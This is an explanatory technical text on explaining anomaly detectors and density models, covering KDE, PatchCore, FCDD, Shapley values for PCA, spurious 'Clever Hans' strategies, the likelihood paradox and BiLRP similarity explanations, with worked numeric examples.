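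Some detectors use all three steps. *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-class Classification* (2020) runs KDE on the features of a trained network and explains the result with integrated gradients and another gradient-based method. PatchCore, a detector for industrial images, compares the network features of each image patch with those of stored normal patches. It finds the distance from each patch to the closest normal patch, then takes the largest of these distances over the whole image.

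### D2Neighbors

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann and colleagues study a simple detector that they call D2Neighbors. It works directly on pixels and stores the normal training images u_j. Its score is

o(x) = −(1/γ) · log( (1/N) Σ exp(−γ‖x − u_j‖²) )

where N is the number of training images. Apart from the factor 1/N, this is the KDE score. The factor keeps the score from going negative. Without it, an input identical to both training points in the two-point example would score −0.69, and with it the input scores 0. It also raises the score of 3.99 to 4.69.

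The backward pass is the same as for KDE. It divides the score among the training images, with most going to the nearest, and then among the pixels in proportion to their squared differences. In the example, the first feature now receives 4.66, which is more than its squared difference of 4, because the rule also distributes the added constant.

Kauffmann and colleagues choose γ so that the effective number of neighbours averages a quarter of the training set. With 200 training images, about 50 would contribute to a typical score. This makes D2Neighbors much less dependent on the single nearest image than it is in the two-point example.

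They also try versions that replace the square with another power of the pixel differences. A higher power gives small differences less weight relative to large ones. Suppose a defect changes one pixel by 1, while harmless noise changes 100 other pixels by 0.1 each. With absolute differences, the noise contributes 10 to the distance and the defect 1. With squares, each contributes 1. With fourth powers, the defect still contributes 1, but the noise contributes only 0.01.

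### Reading relevance by frequency

A pixel heatmap can show relevance scattered over the background without showing whether it comes from a slow change in lighting, fine grain or some other pattern. To tell these apart, one can express the image as a sum of waves and compute how much relevance each wave receives.

*Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) introduced a way to do this for signals such as audio, whose individual time points are hard for people to interpret. It adds a layer that converts the signal into frequencies and a second layer that converts it back, so the model's input and output don't change. The backward pass can stop between the two layers, where the features are frequencies. The method needs no retraining and can start from relevances that another attribution method has already computed.

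For D2Neighbors, Kauffmann and colleagues use the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a weighted sum of cosine patterns v_k, from coarse to fine. These patterns are at right angles to one another and have length one, so the sum of v_k v_kᵀ over all of them is the identity matrix. Inserting the identity into the squared distance changes nothing, but it breaks the distance into terms that each involve two pixels and one frequency. With Δ_j = x − u_j, the resulting rule is

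R_ii′k = Σ R_j · [Δ_j]_i [Δ_j]_i′ [v_k]_i [v_k]_i′ / (ε + ‖Δ_j‖²)

where the sum runs over the training images j, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero when x matches a training image. Nobody can look at every pair of pixels, so the next step is to add up the terms. Write c_jk for the amount of pattern k in the difference Δ_j, which is the dot product of the two. Three sums are useful:

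- Over the second pixel: R_ik = Σ R_j · [Δ_j]_i [v_k]_i c_jk / (ε + ‖Δ_j‖²), the relevance of frequency k at pixel i.
- Over both pixels: R_k = Σ R_j · c_jk² / (ε + ‖Δ_j‖²), the relevance of frequency k in the whole image.
- Over the second pixel and all frequencies: R_i = Σ R_j · [Δ_j]_i² / (ε + ‖Δ_j‖²), which is the pixel rule from before.

An image of two pixels is enough to see how this works. Suppose there is one training image, and x is brighter than it by 3 at the first pixel and by 1 at the second. The squared distance is 10, and with a single training image this is also the score. Two pixels have only two patterns, one for overall brightness and one for contrast. The difference (3, 1) is the sum of a brightness part (2, 2) and a contrast part (1, −1). Multiplying each pixel's total difference by its part in each pattern gives the joint relevances:

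| | Brightness | Contrast | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 9 |
| Second pixel | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 × (−1) = −1 | 1 |
| Sum | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The sums on the right are the usual pixel heatmap, and those at the bottom are the frequency explanation. Individual entries can be negative even though these sums can't. The contrast pattern makes the second pixel darker, but x is brighter there, so the pattern reduces the deviation at that pixel.

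The frequency sums don't show where in the image a difference lies, because each cosine pattern covers the whole image. A difference confined to one pixel spreads over both coarse and fine patterns. For example, (2, 0) splits evenly into brightness and contrast. High relevance at fine frequencies could therefore come from faint noise everywhere or from a tiny scratch. The joint relevances R_ik can distinguish these cases because they also show where the fine-frequency relevance lies.

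### When the largest error is on the wrong feature

The feature with the largest error in an autoencoder's residual map is not necessarily the one that went wrong. Takeishi (2019) points out in *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection* that an abnormal value in one feature can cause a large error in another. The paper studies principal component analysis (PCA), a linear counterpart of the autoencoder that keeps only the directions in which the data vary most.

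Suppose three sensors, A, B and C, normally deviate from their averages in the ratio 3:1:1, so a reading of (33, 11, 11) is normal. Then A fails and reports 44. PCA finds the closest reading with the right ratio, which is (42, 14, 14), so the squared errors are 4, 9 and 9. The residual map gives B and C higher scores than A, even though they are working properly, because PCA adjusted its whole reconstruction to fit the faulty value.

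Takeishi's remedy is to compute Shapley values of the reconstruction error, which requires choosing a value for each absent feature. A common approach treats the features as independent and, in the simplest case, replaces each absent one with its average. Takeishi instead fills in absent features based on the ones present, using the probability distribution that comes with PCA. If only A's 44 is present, B and C become 14.7 each, which fits the ratio and gives no error.

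| Attribution | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual map | 4 | 9 | 9 | 22 |
| Shapley, absent sensors set to their averages | 88 | −33 | −33 | 22 |
| Shapley, absent sensors filled in from the others | 11.4 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 22 |

(The last row ignores measurement noise and a constant factor in Takeishi's definition.) Both Shapley versions identify A, but the one that uses averages gives much larger numbers that partly cancel. It scores combinations such as (44, 0, 0), which are far more anomalous than the reading being explained. Takeishi makes this objection to an earlier method that applied Shapley values to autoencoders, because anomaly detection by reconstruction only makes sense when the features depend on one another.

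Takeishi tested the method on data from 87 cars with 11 features each, such as weight and engine size, replacing one value at a time with that feature's highest value in the test set. The altered feature had the largest residual in 31.6 percent of the 957 trials and the largest Shapley value in 48.4 percent. It was among the top three in 60.5 percent of trials for residuals and 80.1 percent for Shapley values. The Shapley values were clearly better, but they still ranked another feature first in more than half the trials. Some of the changes may have been too small to detect, since a car could already have had nearly the highest value.

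On ten standard anomaly detection datasets, the two kinds of explanation often agreed, with median correlations ranging from 0.66 to 0.99 for the anomalous examples. A residual map is therefore often a reasonable shortcut, but you can't tell from the map alone when it is misleading.

Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because the number of feature subsets doubles with each added feature. Takeishi therefore samples the subsets at random. The propagation rules need only one backward pass. PCA has an exact formula for filling in absent features, but a deep autoencoder does not, so extending the method to images would require a second model to estimate the missing pixels, and that model's errors would affect the explanation.

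### Detectors that output a heatmap

Another option is to build the detector so that its score is already a sum over image regions. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, do this with Fully Convolutional Data Description (FCDD). Its network turns an image into a small grid of numbers, and each number depends only on one patch of the image. A formula makes the numbers non-negative:

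A = √(φ² + 1) − 1

The anomaly score is the sum of A over the grid, so the grid is an exact patch-level explanation of the score and requires no choice of propagation rule.

The reference point is a centre that the network learns during training, and a patch mapped to this centre contributes nothing to the score. Training lowers the score for normal images and raises it for anomalous ones, so FCDD needs some examples of anomalies. These can be unrelated photographs or, for factory products, normal images with coloured blobs pasted in. The choice of examples affects the explanation as well as the detection. When aeroplanes were the normal class, the heatmaps concentrated more on the main object as more anomalous examples were used.

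FCDD gets from the grid to individual pixels by spreading each number over its patch as a Gaussian blur. This adds the assumption that pixels near the centre of a patch usually influence the network most. The blur has the same shape for every patch, regardless of what the network responded to inside it.

Liznerski and colleagues tested the heatmaps on MVTec-AD, a collection of photographs of 15 kinds of factory products and materials in which annotators have outlined the defects. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random defective pixel scores higher than a random normal one. FCDD averaged 0.92, compared with 0.86 and 0.82 for the residual maps of two autoencoders. Adding one outlined example of each type of defect to the training data raised FCDD's average to 0.96. The average also depended on the width of the blur, and was 0.86 with the narrowest setting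 and 0.92 with the best one. In a separate comparison of networks, enlarging the patches from 53 to 243 pixels across lowered the average from 0.88 to 0.75.

These numbers depend on both how well the detector finds defects and how well the heatmap shows what the detector used. An autoencoder that responds to harmless texture would get a low AUC even if its residual map explained its score perfectly. FCDD also benefited from a network pretrained on a large collection of photographs.

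Restricting the network to patches makes detection somewhat less accurate. On a benchmark of 30 ImageNet classes, FCDD reached a detection AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.97 for a similar one-class model without the restriction. Like a decision tree that replaces a clustering, FCDD explains only its own output, so its heatmaps cannot explain a detector that a factory already uses.

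## What spurious strategies were found in anomaly and density models?

Checking whether an anomaly detector relies on the right features requires knowing where the anomaly is. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* uses two image collections in which the anomalies can be located. MNIST-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and added stripes, to MNIST's handwritten digits. Subtracting the original digit from the corrupted one shows which pixels changed. MVTec-AD contains factory photographs with outlined defects.

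The study compares KDE, an autoencoder and a deep one-class model. The deep model takes its features from a network already trained as a classifier. The experimenters also tuned its last layer on a validation set with some anomalies, which gave it an advantage over the other two. Averaging the published detection scores over the 15 classes of each collection gives these figures, where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance:

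| Average AUC | KDE | Autoencoder | Deep one-class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-C | 57.5 | 89.5 | 69.2 |
| MVTec-AD | 63.6 | 63.1 | 87.9 |

Scores varied widely between classes, which the averages don't show. KDE did best of the three on wood, with 94.7. The deep model scored only 13.7 on digits with altered brightness, which the other two detected perfectly.

### High scores with misplaced heatmaps

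For some correctly detected anomalies, the heatmaps mostly highlighted the wrong features. In a picture of wood with small perforations, nearly all of KDE's relevance was on the grain. One bottle, photographed from above, had a large contamination in the middle, but the autoencoder's relevance was on fine details near the rim. For a zipper that had come open, the deep model's relevance was mostly along the edge where the fabric met the white background.

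All three detectors scored 100 on digits with inverted stripes at the left and right of the image, but their heatmaps differed on one such digit shown in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020). KDE's relevance covered the stripes and parts of the digit. The autoencoder's was similar but had stray patches in the corners, and the deep model's was concentrated on vertical edges. The deep model might therefore miss a stripe that faded in gradually, and a test set with only sharp stripes would not reveal this.

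To find more cases, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* defines a "Clever Hans score" for each detector and class. It is the AUC minus the cosine similarity between the heatmap and the true anomaly, with both on a scale up to 100. The cosine similarity is 100 if the heatmap is proportional to the true anomaly and 0 if they don't overlap. The table shows some of the highest scores, with the cosine similarity recovered by subtraction:

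| Detector | Class | AUC | Cosine similarity | Clever Hans score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep one-class | Toothbrush | 96.4 | 20.4 | 76.0 |
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 95.0 | 25.9 | 69.1 |
| KDE | Wood | 94.7 | 32.1 | 62.6 |
| KDE | Zipper | 61.4 | 7.7 | 53.7 |
| KDE | Spattered digits | 44.5 | 13.5 | 31.0 |

The last two rows show a problem with the Clever Hans score. KDE was only slightly better than chance on zippers and worse than chance on spattered digits, so there were few correct outputs that a spurious strategy could explain. Spattered digits still had KDE's third-highest score on MNIST-C.

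The Clever Hans score subtracts the heatmap's cosine similarity from the detector's AUC, but the two have different baselines. A useless detector has an AUC of 50, while the cosine similarity of a useless heatmap depends on the size of the defect. A uniform heatmap gets 10 if the defect covers 1 percent of the image and 50 if it covers 25 percent. Small defects therefore push the score up.

A detector can also get a high score while relying only on the defect. Suppose it finds every defect, and its heatmap evenly covers a quarter of the defect's pixels and nothing else. Its cosine similarity is 50, so its Clever Hans score is 50. A detector that guesses at random and has a heatmap entirely off the defect also gets 50. The score is useful for choosing which classes to inspect, but it doesn't measure how common spurious strategies are. High AUC together with low cosine similarity, as for the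 toothbrush, bottle and wood, is better evidence of a spurious strategy than the difference between the two alone.

### Why KDE responds to wood grain

*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* traces these strategies to the structure of the detectors. It shows that the anomaly score in KDE can become the distance from the average training image.

KDE's score is a soft minimum of the squared distances d_j = ‖x − x_j‖² from the input to the N training images. Let d̄ be the average of these distances for the given input. Taking d̄ out of the sum gives

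o(x) = d̄ − (1/γ) · log Σ exp(−γ(d_j − d̄))

With thousands of pixels, the distances between randomly chosen images tend to become similar, so each d_j is close to d̄. If γ(d_j − d̄) is near zero, each exponential is about 1 − γ(d_j − d̄). The deviations from an average add up to zero, so the whole sum is about N:

o(x) ≈ d̄ − (1/γ) · log N

The average squared distance from x to a set of points equals its squared distance to their mean μ plus the spread of the set around μ. The spread is the same for every input, so

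o(x) ≈ ‖x − μ‖² + constant

This requires a small γ as well as similar distances. Suppose two training images are at squared distances of 99 and 101. With γ at 0.1, the exact score is 93.02 and the approximation gives 93.07. With γ at 10, the exact score is 99.00, the squared distance to the nearer image, while the approximation gives 99.93. The experimenters chose the γ that best fitted held-out normal images, which does not guarantee a small value.

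The mean is a poor standard of normality for wood. Suppose each board has 50,000 pixels, either light (0) or dark (1), and the grain darkens 20 percent of them, in different places on each board. The average board is then a uniform 0.2, with no grain. A normal board's squared distance from this average is 8,000, because each dark pixel contributes 0.64 and each light pixel 0.04. A stain that darkens 500 light pixels adds only 300, as does grain that covers 21 percent of the board, so the detector cannot distinguish a stained board from one with slightly denser grain. A blank board, with no dark pixels, would score as more normal than any real board because its distance is only 2,000.

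The same effect would explain KDE's AUC of about 8 on two kinds of blurred digits. Averaging many digits produces a grey smudge, and blurring a digit moves it closer to that smudge, so KDE scores most blurred digits as more normal than clean ones.

But the large share of relevance on the grain does not prove that KDE used the grain to find defects. In the example, grain accounts for nearly all the distance on both normal and stained boards, and it can change how the boards rank only if its contribution differs between them.

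*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* reports a test in which KDE's similarity function was changed to blur each image horizontally before comparing, which weakens the vertical grain. The AUC on wood fell from 94.7 to 87, and the average cosine similarity rose from 0.34 to 0.38. The grain had apparently helped because it happened to differ between the normal and defective boards in the test set. The review therefore treats 87 as the more realistic estimate of how KDE would do on other wood. However, the rise in cosine similarity is small, and some of the fall in AUC could have come from blurring the defects.

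### The autoencoder and the deep model

If an input is very different from the training data, an autoencoder's reconstruction may not resemble normal data either, so the residual map may not show what is anomalous about the input. For example, one MNIST-C corruption replaces a digit with its outline, turning the white interior black. The autoencoder's relevance was only on the outline, although the missing interior was the larger change. In the bottle image, the autoencoder could reproduce the contamination more easily than some normal details near the rim, so those details had larger errors.

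The deep model measures distance between features, and its feature extractor amplifies some differences between images and suppresses others. This helps a classifier ignore variation that doesn't matter for its classes, but an anomaly detector may need that variation, because nobody knows in advance what a defect will look like.

*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* concludes that, unlike in classifiers, these strategies come mainly from the models and not from correlations in the data. For KDE the argument is convincing, at least when γ is small, because more photographs of normal boards would only give a more precise estimate of the same grainless average. But *A Unifying Review* attributes KDE's high score on wood to a correlation in the test set. The two accounts are compatible, since the structure of KDE made it respond to grain, and the boards in the test set made it look as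 if KDE was detecting defects.

### Averaging several detectors

Since the three detectors have different weaknesses, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* also tests averaging their scores, after rescaling each detector's scores to mean 0 and variance 1 on the normal training images. On MVTec-AD, the combined detector had a lower AUC than the deep model but also a lower Clever Hans score, and the study ranks it first when considering both measures.

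Part of that improvement is arithmetic, because lowering the AUC also lowers the Clever Hans score. The heatmaps are better evidence, because they covered a wider range of features and overlapped the defects more often, although they were still far from the annotations. The study compares the average to a logical "or", in which any one detector can flag an anomaly. But if only one of the three detectors responds to a defect, averaging cuts that response to a third.

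Averaging anomaly detectors cannot remove errors that they all share. *What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series* (Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 detectors on 25 years of hourly data from a French nuclear power plant, where leaves and other debris can clog the cooling-water filters. A plain average of all 29 ranked in the top six, but many of the detectors raised the same false alarms. Two of these alarms coincided with scheduled reactor shutdowns, which were real departures from normal operation but had nothing to do with clogged filters.

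### A change in image resizing

The wood test altered a detector to see whether its accuracy depended on grain. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann and colleagues instead altered the images, in a way that could easily happen in a factory. They studied D2Neighbors, which compares an image's pixels with those of stored normal images. They kept only the five of the 15 MVTec categories (bottle, capsule, pill, toothbrush and wood) in which it classified defects with an F1 score above about 0.9. The F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of defects caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Because of this selection, the results don't show what happens where the detector was already weak.

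In the pixel heatmaps, much of the relevance fell on the defects, but some was scattered over the background. Splitting the relevance by frequency showed that the background part came mostly from high frequencies, meaning fine detail such as printed text on the capsules, specks on the pills and individual toothbrush bristles. The defects appeared mostly at middle frequencies.

Much of the fine detail was a by-product of how the experimenters had shrunk the photographs to 224 by 224 pixels. They had used nearest-neighbour resizing, which is fast but leaves jagged noise because it takes one original pixel for each new pixel and discards those around it. To simulate a software update after deployment, they resized the test images with antialiasing, which blends neighbouring pixels and gives a smoother picture.

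Although the images improved, D2Neighbors' average F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defects it missed rose from 4 to 26 percent.

A simplified calculation shows how better images can hide defects. Suppose each image has 50,000 pixels with random noise of variance 0.0025. Between a new image and a stored one, noise alone then contributes about 250 to the squared distance. A defect that changes 500 pixels by 0.5 each adds 125. If antialiasing averages groups of four pixels, it cuts the noise variance in new images to a quarter, while the stored images stay noisy:

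| Squared distance | Normal image | Defective image |
|---|---|---|
| Old resizing | 250 | 375 |
| New resizing | 156 | 281 |

With an alarm threshold of 310, the detector catches the defect under the old resizing and misses it under the new one. The defect still adds 125 to the score, but the score had exceeded the threshold only because the noise also added to it.

In this example, the defective image still scores higher than the normal one, so lowering the threshold would solve the problem. Because F1 scores depend on the threshold, they don't show how much of the actual loss came from an outdated threshold and how much from a reduced ability to tell defective items from normal ones. A factory that doesn't know its images have changed would miss the same defects in either case.

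Kauffmann and colleagues repeated the experiment with other ways of measuring pixel differences and with PatchCore, the detector that compares network features of image patches. They then added a blur covering 11 by 11 pixels at the input of each detector, before training:

| Average F1 score | No blur, old resizing | No blur, new resizing | Blur, old resizing | Blur, new resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
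| D2Neighbors, absolute differences (ℓ1) | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors, squares (ℓ2) | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors, fourth powers (ℓ4) | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The order of the three D2Neighbors versions fits the diagnosis. The version with the highest power, which gives small differences the least weight, lost the least on average. The clearest case was capsules, which lay on a rough surface that produced noise throughout the image. The absolute-difference version fell from 0.91 to 0.45 on capsules, while the fourth-power version fell only from 0.90 to 0.88. The pattern did not always hold. On toothbrushes, the fourth-power version fell from 0.90 to 0.75, and the absolute-difference version from 0.97 to 0.87.

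PatchCore's score also fell most on toothbrushes, from 0.89 to 0.64. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that its feature extractor responds strongly to the regular pattern of bristles, and that antialiasing made the thin, bent bristles too faint to detect. This is a hypothesis, because they ran their frequency analysis on D2Neighbors, not PatchCore.

If the detectors failed because fine detail had disappeared, training them on blurred images should make the change in resizing harmless. It did, but this is weak evidence, because a strong blur makes the two versions of each image nearly identical, so almost any detector would give them similar scores.

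Under the old resizing, blurring away fine detail lowered the average F1 score by 0.01 for one detector and raised it for the other three. The detectors had therefore been using fine detail that they did not need, at least for the defects in these five categories. The same blur could hide a hairline crack, so it is not a safe default for every product.

On wood, the blur raised the F1 score of the standard D2Neighbors from 0.93 to 0.95, whereas blurring the grain had lowered KDE's AUC by almost 8 points. The two experiments used different accuracy measures and different blurs, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they leave it unclear how much the grain helped.

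### Detectors in use in 2026

Newer detectors also seem sensitive to image preparation. In a broader audit, *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment*, Szklarzewski, George and colleagues (2026) tested 19 detectors on photographs of reflective metal parts from Los Alamos National Laboratory. They divided the photographs into three groups by colour and measured how accuracy changed with greyscale images or higher resolutions.

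No detector was reliably best. Switching to greyscale lowered the CFlow detector's F1 score by 0.44 in one colour group and raised it by 0.56 in another, from a starting score of 0.17. These scores average the F1 for normal and defective parts. PatchCore improved by between 0.05 and 0.27 in all three groups at the highest resolution. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since one group had only 49 test images, 10 of them with defects.

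The audit also ran the detectors on their training images, which were all supposed to be normal, and marked those that at least six detectors flagged. Removing the marked images raised PatchCore's score in one group from 0.50 to 0.76 but lowered CFlow's score in another group from 0.72 to 0.31. Szklarzewski and colleagues therefore recommend that experts review such images before anyone discards them.

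These results show that the detectors depend on colour, resolution and the choice of normal examples, but they do not show that the detectors use spurious features. Colour could be a real sign of a defect or a result of the lighting. The studies on MVTec-AD had compared heatmaps with the true locations of defects, but the experimenters could not do so here because the dataset had no outlines of the defects.

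### Density models that favour unfamiliar images

Deep generative models learn the distribution of their training data well enough to produce new examples, and many also assign a probability density to any input. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that these models often don't give unfamiliar images the low densities one would expect.

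Glow, a model trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles from the CIFAR-10 dataset, assigned higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers averaged 2.389, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. Since each image has 3,072 values, the model rated the average house number as about 3,300 bits more likely than the average new CIFAR-10 image.

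A model trained on pictures of clothing also assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits, and two other types of generative model showed the same effect. The reverse did not hold for house numbers, as a model trained on them did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images. Images of a single uniform colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model.

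Nalisnick and colleagues give an explanation similar to the one for KDE. They approximate the log density around the average image by its slope and curvature. If two datasets have the same average, the slope terms cancel, and the difference in mean log density is half the curvature times the difference in variance. The curvature is negative near a peak, so the dataset with less variance gets the higher likelihood. For a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the log density is −x²/2 plus a constant. Ignoring the constant, data with mean 0 and variance 0.25 have an average log density of −0.125, higher than the −0.5 for data with variance 1, even though the model fits the latter perfectly.

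SVHN and CIFAR-10 have similar averages, but SVHN has less variance in all three colour channels, so it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, in the paper's words. Shifting pixels towards mid-grey raised the likelihood of both collections, as this account predicts. The calculation approximates both the data and the model, and it applies most directly to a restricted version of Glow. In the ordinary version, a separate term for how the network stretches or compresses space accounted for most of SVHN's likelihood advantage.

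Averaging didn't help the density models. Nalisnick and colleagues averaged the likelihoods of five Glow models trained from different starting points, and the results were almost identical to those of a single model. The five models had the same structure and therefore the same weakness, whereas the three anomaly detectors were of different types.

*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) cites two papers from 2021 showing that the problem can arise even when a model has learned the density perfectly. For example, in a Gaussian with 3,072 independent values, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the density is highest where every value is 0, but samples almost always lie at a squared distance of about 3,072 from that point. An all-zero input therefore has the highest density but is nothing like the data. For this reason, some researchers test whether an input's likelihood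 is typical of the training data, and treat unusually high values as suspicious too.

The preference for simple images has persisted. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reproduced the house-number result and found the effect especially strong when the training images were more complex than the unfamiliar ones. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) found the same tendency within CIFAR-10, where the test images with the highest estimated density had smooth backgrounds and little fine detail across many networks. The problem may be less serious outside images, since *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) starts from the observation that it is rare in tabular data.

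### Separating content from background

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) found that the likelihood a generative model gave to a bacterial DNA sequence depended heavily on the sequence's share of the letters G and C. The model was trained on sequences from known bacteria and tested on whether it could detect sequences from unknown ones, where its AUC was only 0.626. The share of G and C varies from 16.5 to 75 percent among bacteria, so an unknown bacterium could get a high likelihood just by having the right proportion.

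Their remedy treats each input as a mixture of background, such as the overall share of G and C, and meaningful content, such as patterns specific to certain bacteria. They train a second model on sequences in which they have randomly changed some of the letters, usually 10 to 20 percent. This destroys most of the specific patterns but preserves the background statistics. The new score is the difference between the two log likelihoods:

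LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

where p is the original model and p₀ the background model. If both models capture the background equally well, its contribution cancels. An example with invented numbers shows the effect:

| | Background, both models | Content, original model | Content, background model | Original log likelihood | LLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | −50 | −10 | −30 | −60 | 20 |
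| Unfamiliar input | −10 | −40 | −35 | −50 | −5 |

The original model rates the unfamiliar input as more likely because that input has a simple background, whereas the likelihood ratio ranks the familiar input higher. For models that predict a sequence one element at a time, both log likelihoods are sums over the elements, so the log of the ratio can be split into each element's contribution without a propagation rule.

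Ren and colleagues report that the ratio clearly improved detection for both DNA and images. This supports their claim that background had been distorting the likelihood, but other explanations remain possible. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) attributes the failures to the simplicity of the images and corrects for complexity without a background model. Smooth backgrounds are also simple, so the two explanations often lead to the same prediction.

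The ratio can introduce a new dependence on irrelevant features. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) tested several versions of the ratio on CIFAR-10 and images of house numbers, varying the brightness of the house numbers. One version had an AUC of 0.995 on very dark images, 0.947 at normal brightness and 0.312 on very bright ones, so testing only the original images would not have revealed the dependence.

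The method also requires users to discover the background statistics of their data and then train a model of them, as *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) points out. For DNA, the share of G and C was already a standard measure. In a new collection of images, the relevant background could be lighting, camera noise or something nobody has thought to measure.

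## How can the similarity of two embeddings be explained?

People mostly use embeddings by comparing them. A search engine looks for documents whose embeddings are close to the query's, and a hospital could find past X-rays that resemble a new one. A common measure of closeness is the dot product, which multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and adds up the results, so the similarity depends on both inputs together.

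### Why relevance belongs to pairs

Consider an encoder that simply adds up the two features of its input, so its weights are W = (1, 1) and its embedding is one number. The inputs x = (1, 2) and x′ = (3, 0) both have the embedding 3, so their similarity is 9. Multiplying out the two sums gives

(1 + 2) × (3 + 0) = 1×3 + 1×0 + 2×3 + 2×0 = 3 + 0 + 6 + 0

Each product involves one feature from each input. The 3 comes from the first feature of x together with the first feature of x′, and the 6 comes from the second feature of x together with the first feature of x′. For any linear encoder, the contribution of a pair is

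R_ii′ = x_i · x′_i′ · ⟨W_i, W_i′⟩

where W_i lists the weights from feature i to each entry of the embedding, and the angle brackets stand for a dot product.

Adding up the pair contributions for each feature gives an ordinary heatmap for each input, but the heatmaps no longer show which features matched. Suppose encoder A returns its two features unchanged, and encoder B returns only their sum divided by √2. If both inputs are (1, 1), both encoders give a similarity of 2, and the heatmaps assign 1 to every feature. But with A, each feature matches only itself, and these two pairs contribute 1 each, while with B, all four pairs contribute 0.5 each. If the features were a copyright tag and a horse's mane, only B would treat a tag in one photo and a mane in the other as a partial match.

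For this reason, *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) concludes that explaining similarity requires second-order methods, which assign relevance to pairs of features.

### Hessian times product

Real encoders are not linear, so multiplying out no longer works. In *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020) instead use a Taylor expansion around a reference point where both inputs are shrunk almost to zero. They assume that scaling an input by a positive number scales its embedding by the same number, which holds for networks without biases whose neurons output either zero or a weighted sum of their inputs.

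At the reference point both embeddings are almost zero, and so is the similarity. The first-order terms also vanish, because each multiplies the slope of one embedding by the other embedding. Only the terms that involve a feature from each input are left:

R_ii′ = x_i · x′_i′ · ∂²y / ∂x_i ∂x′_i′

Here y is the similarity. The second derivative measures how much a change in one feature alters the other's effect on y. A table of these derivatives is called a Hessian, so Eberle and colleagues call this method Hessian × Product. On the linear example it again gives 3 and 6. The method extends gradient times input to pairs of features, and both methods suffer from noisy derivatives in deep networks.

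### BiLRP

Their main method, BiLRP, extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to pairs of neurons, one from each input's pass through the encoder. At the top, two neurons in the same position of the two embeddings receive the product of their activations as relevance, and all other pairs receive zero. Each pair (k, k′) then passes its relevance to pairs (j, j′) in the layer below:

R_jj′ = Σ_kk′ [ a_j ρ(w_jk) · a_j′ ρ(w_j′k′) / Σ_jj′ a_j ρ(w_jk) · a_j′ ρ(w_j′k′) ] · R_kk′

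where ρ(w) = w + γ · max(0, w). A pair of neurons receives relevance only if both are active and they feed a pair above that is itself relevant.

The rule comes from deep Taylor decomposition. At its reference point, the activations are low enough that neurons k and k′ are both about to switch off, so the zero- and first-order terms vanish again. The parameter γ ≥ 0 determines how much further to lower the activations that have positive weights. When γ is zero, BiLRP gives the same result as Hessian × Product.

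Applying this rule directly would be impractical, because two layers of 10,000 neurons form 100 million pairs. But the fraction is a product of one factor for j and one for j′, so the two inputs can go through LRP separately. For each entry m of the embedding, ordinary LRP divides that entry among the features of each input, and the results combine at the end:

R_ii′ = Σ_m R_im · R_i′m

An embedding with h entries therefore needs 2h LRP passes, h for each input.

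The toy network from the horse example shows how this works. Let its two hidden neurons be the embedding, so h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, −x₁ + 4x₂), where x₁ is the tag and x₂ is the mane. Photo A has a tag of 2 and a mane of 1, which gives the embedding (5, 2). Photo B has 1 for both, which gives (3, 3). The similarity is 5×3 + 2×3 = 21. With γ at zero, LRP divides the entries like this:

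| | Tag in A | Mane in A | Tag in B | Mane in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| h₂ | −2 | 4 | −1 | 4 |

The tag in A and the mane in B together get 4×1 + (−2)×4 = −4. The same calculation for every pair, with three values of γ, gives:

| γ | Tag in A, tag in B | Tag in A, mane in B | Mane in A, tag in B | Mane in A, mane in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −4 | −2 | 17 | 21 |
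| 0.5 | 8.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 11.8 | 21 |
| Very large | 8 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 21 |

With γ at zero, 2 of the 10 units for the two tags come from h₂, which both tags suppress. The product of two negative shares is positive, so features can count as a match because they both reduce the same neuron's activation. Raising γ reduces the negative shares. At γ = 0.5 the mismatched pairs contribute almost nothing, but at very large values they clearly add to the similarity.

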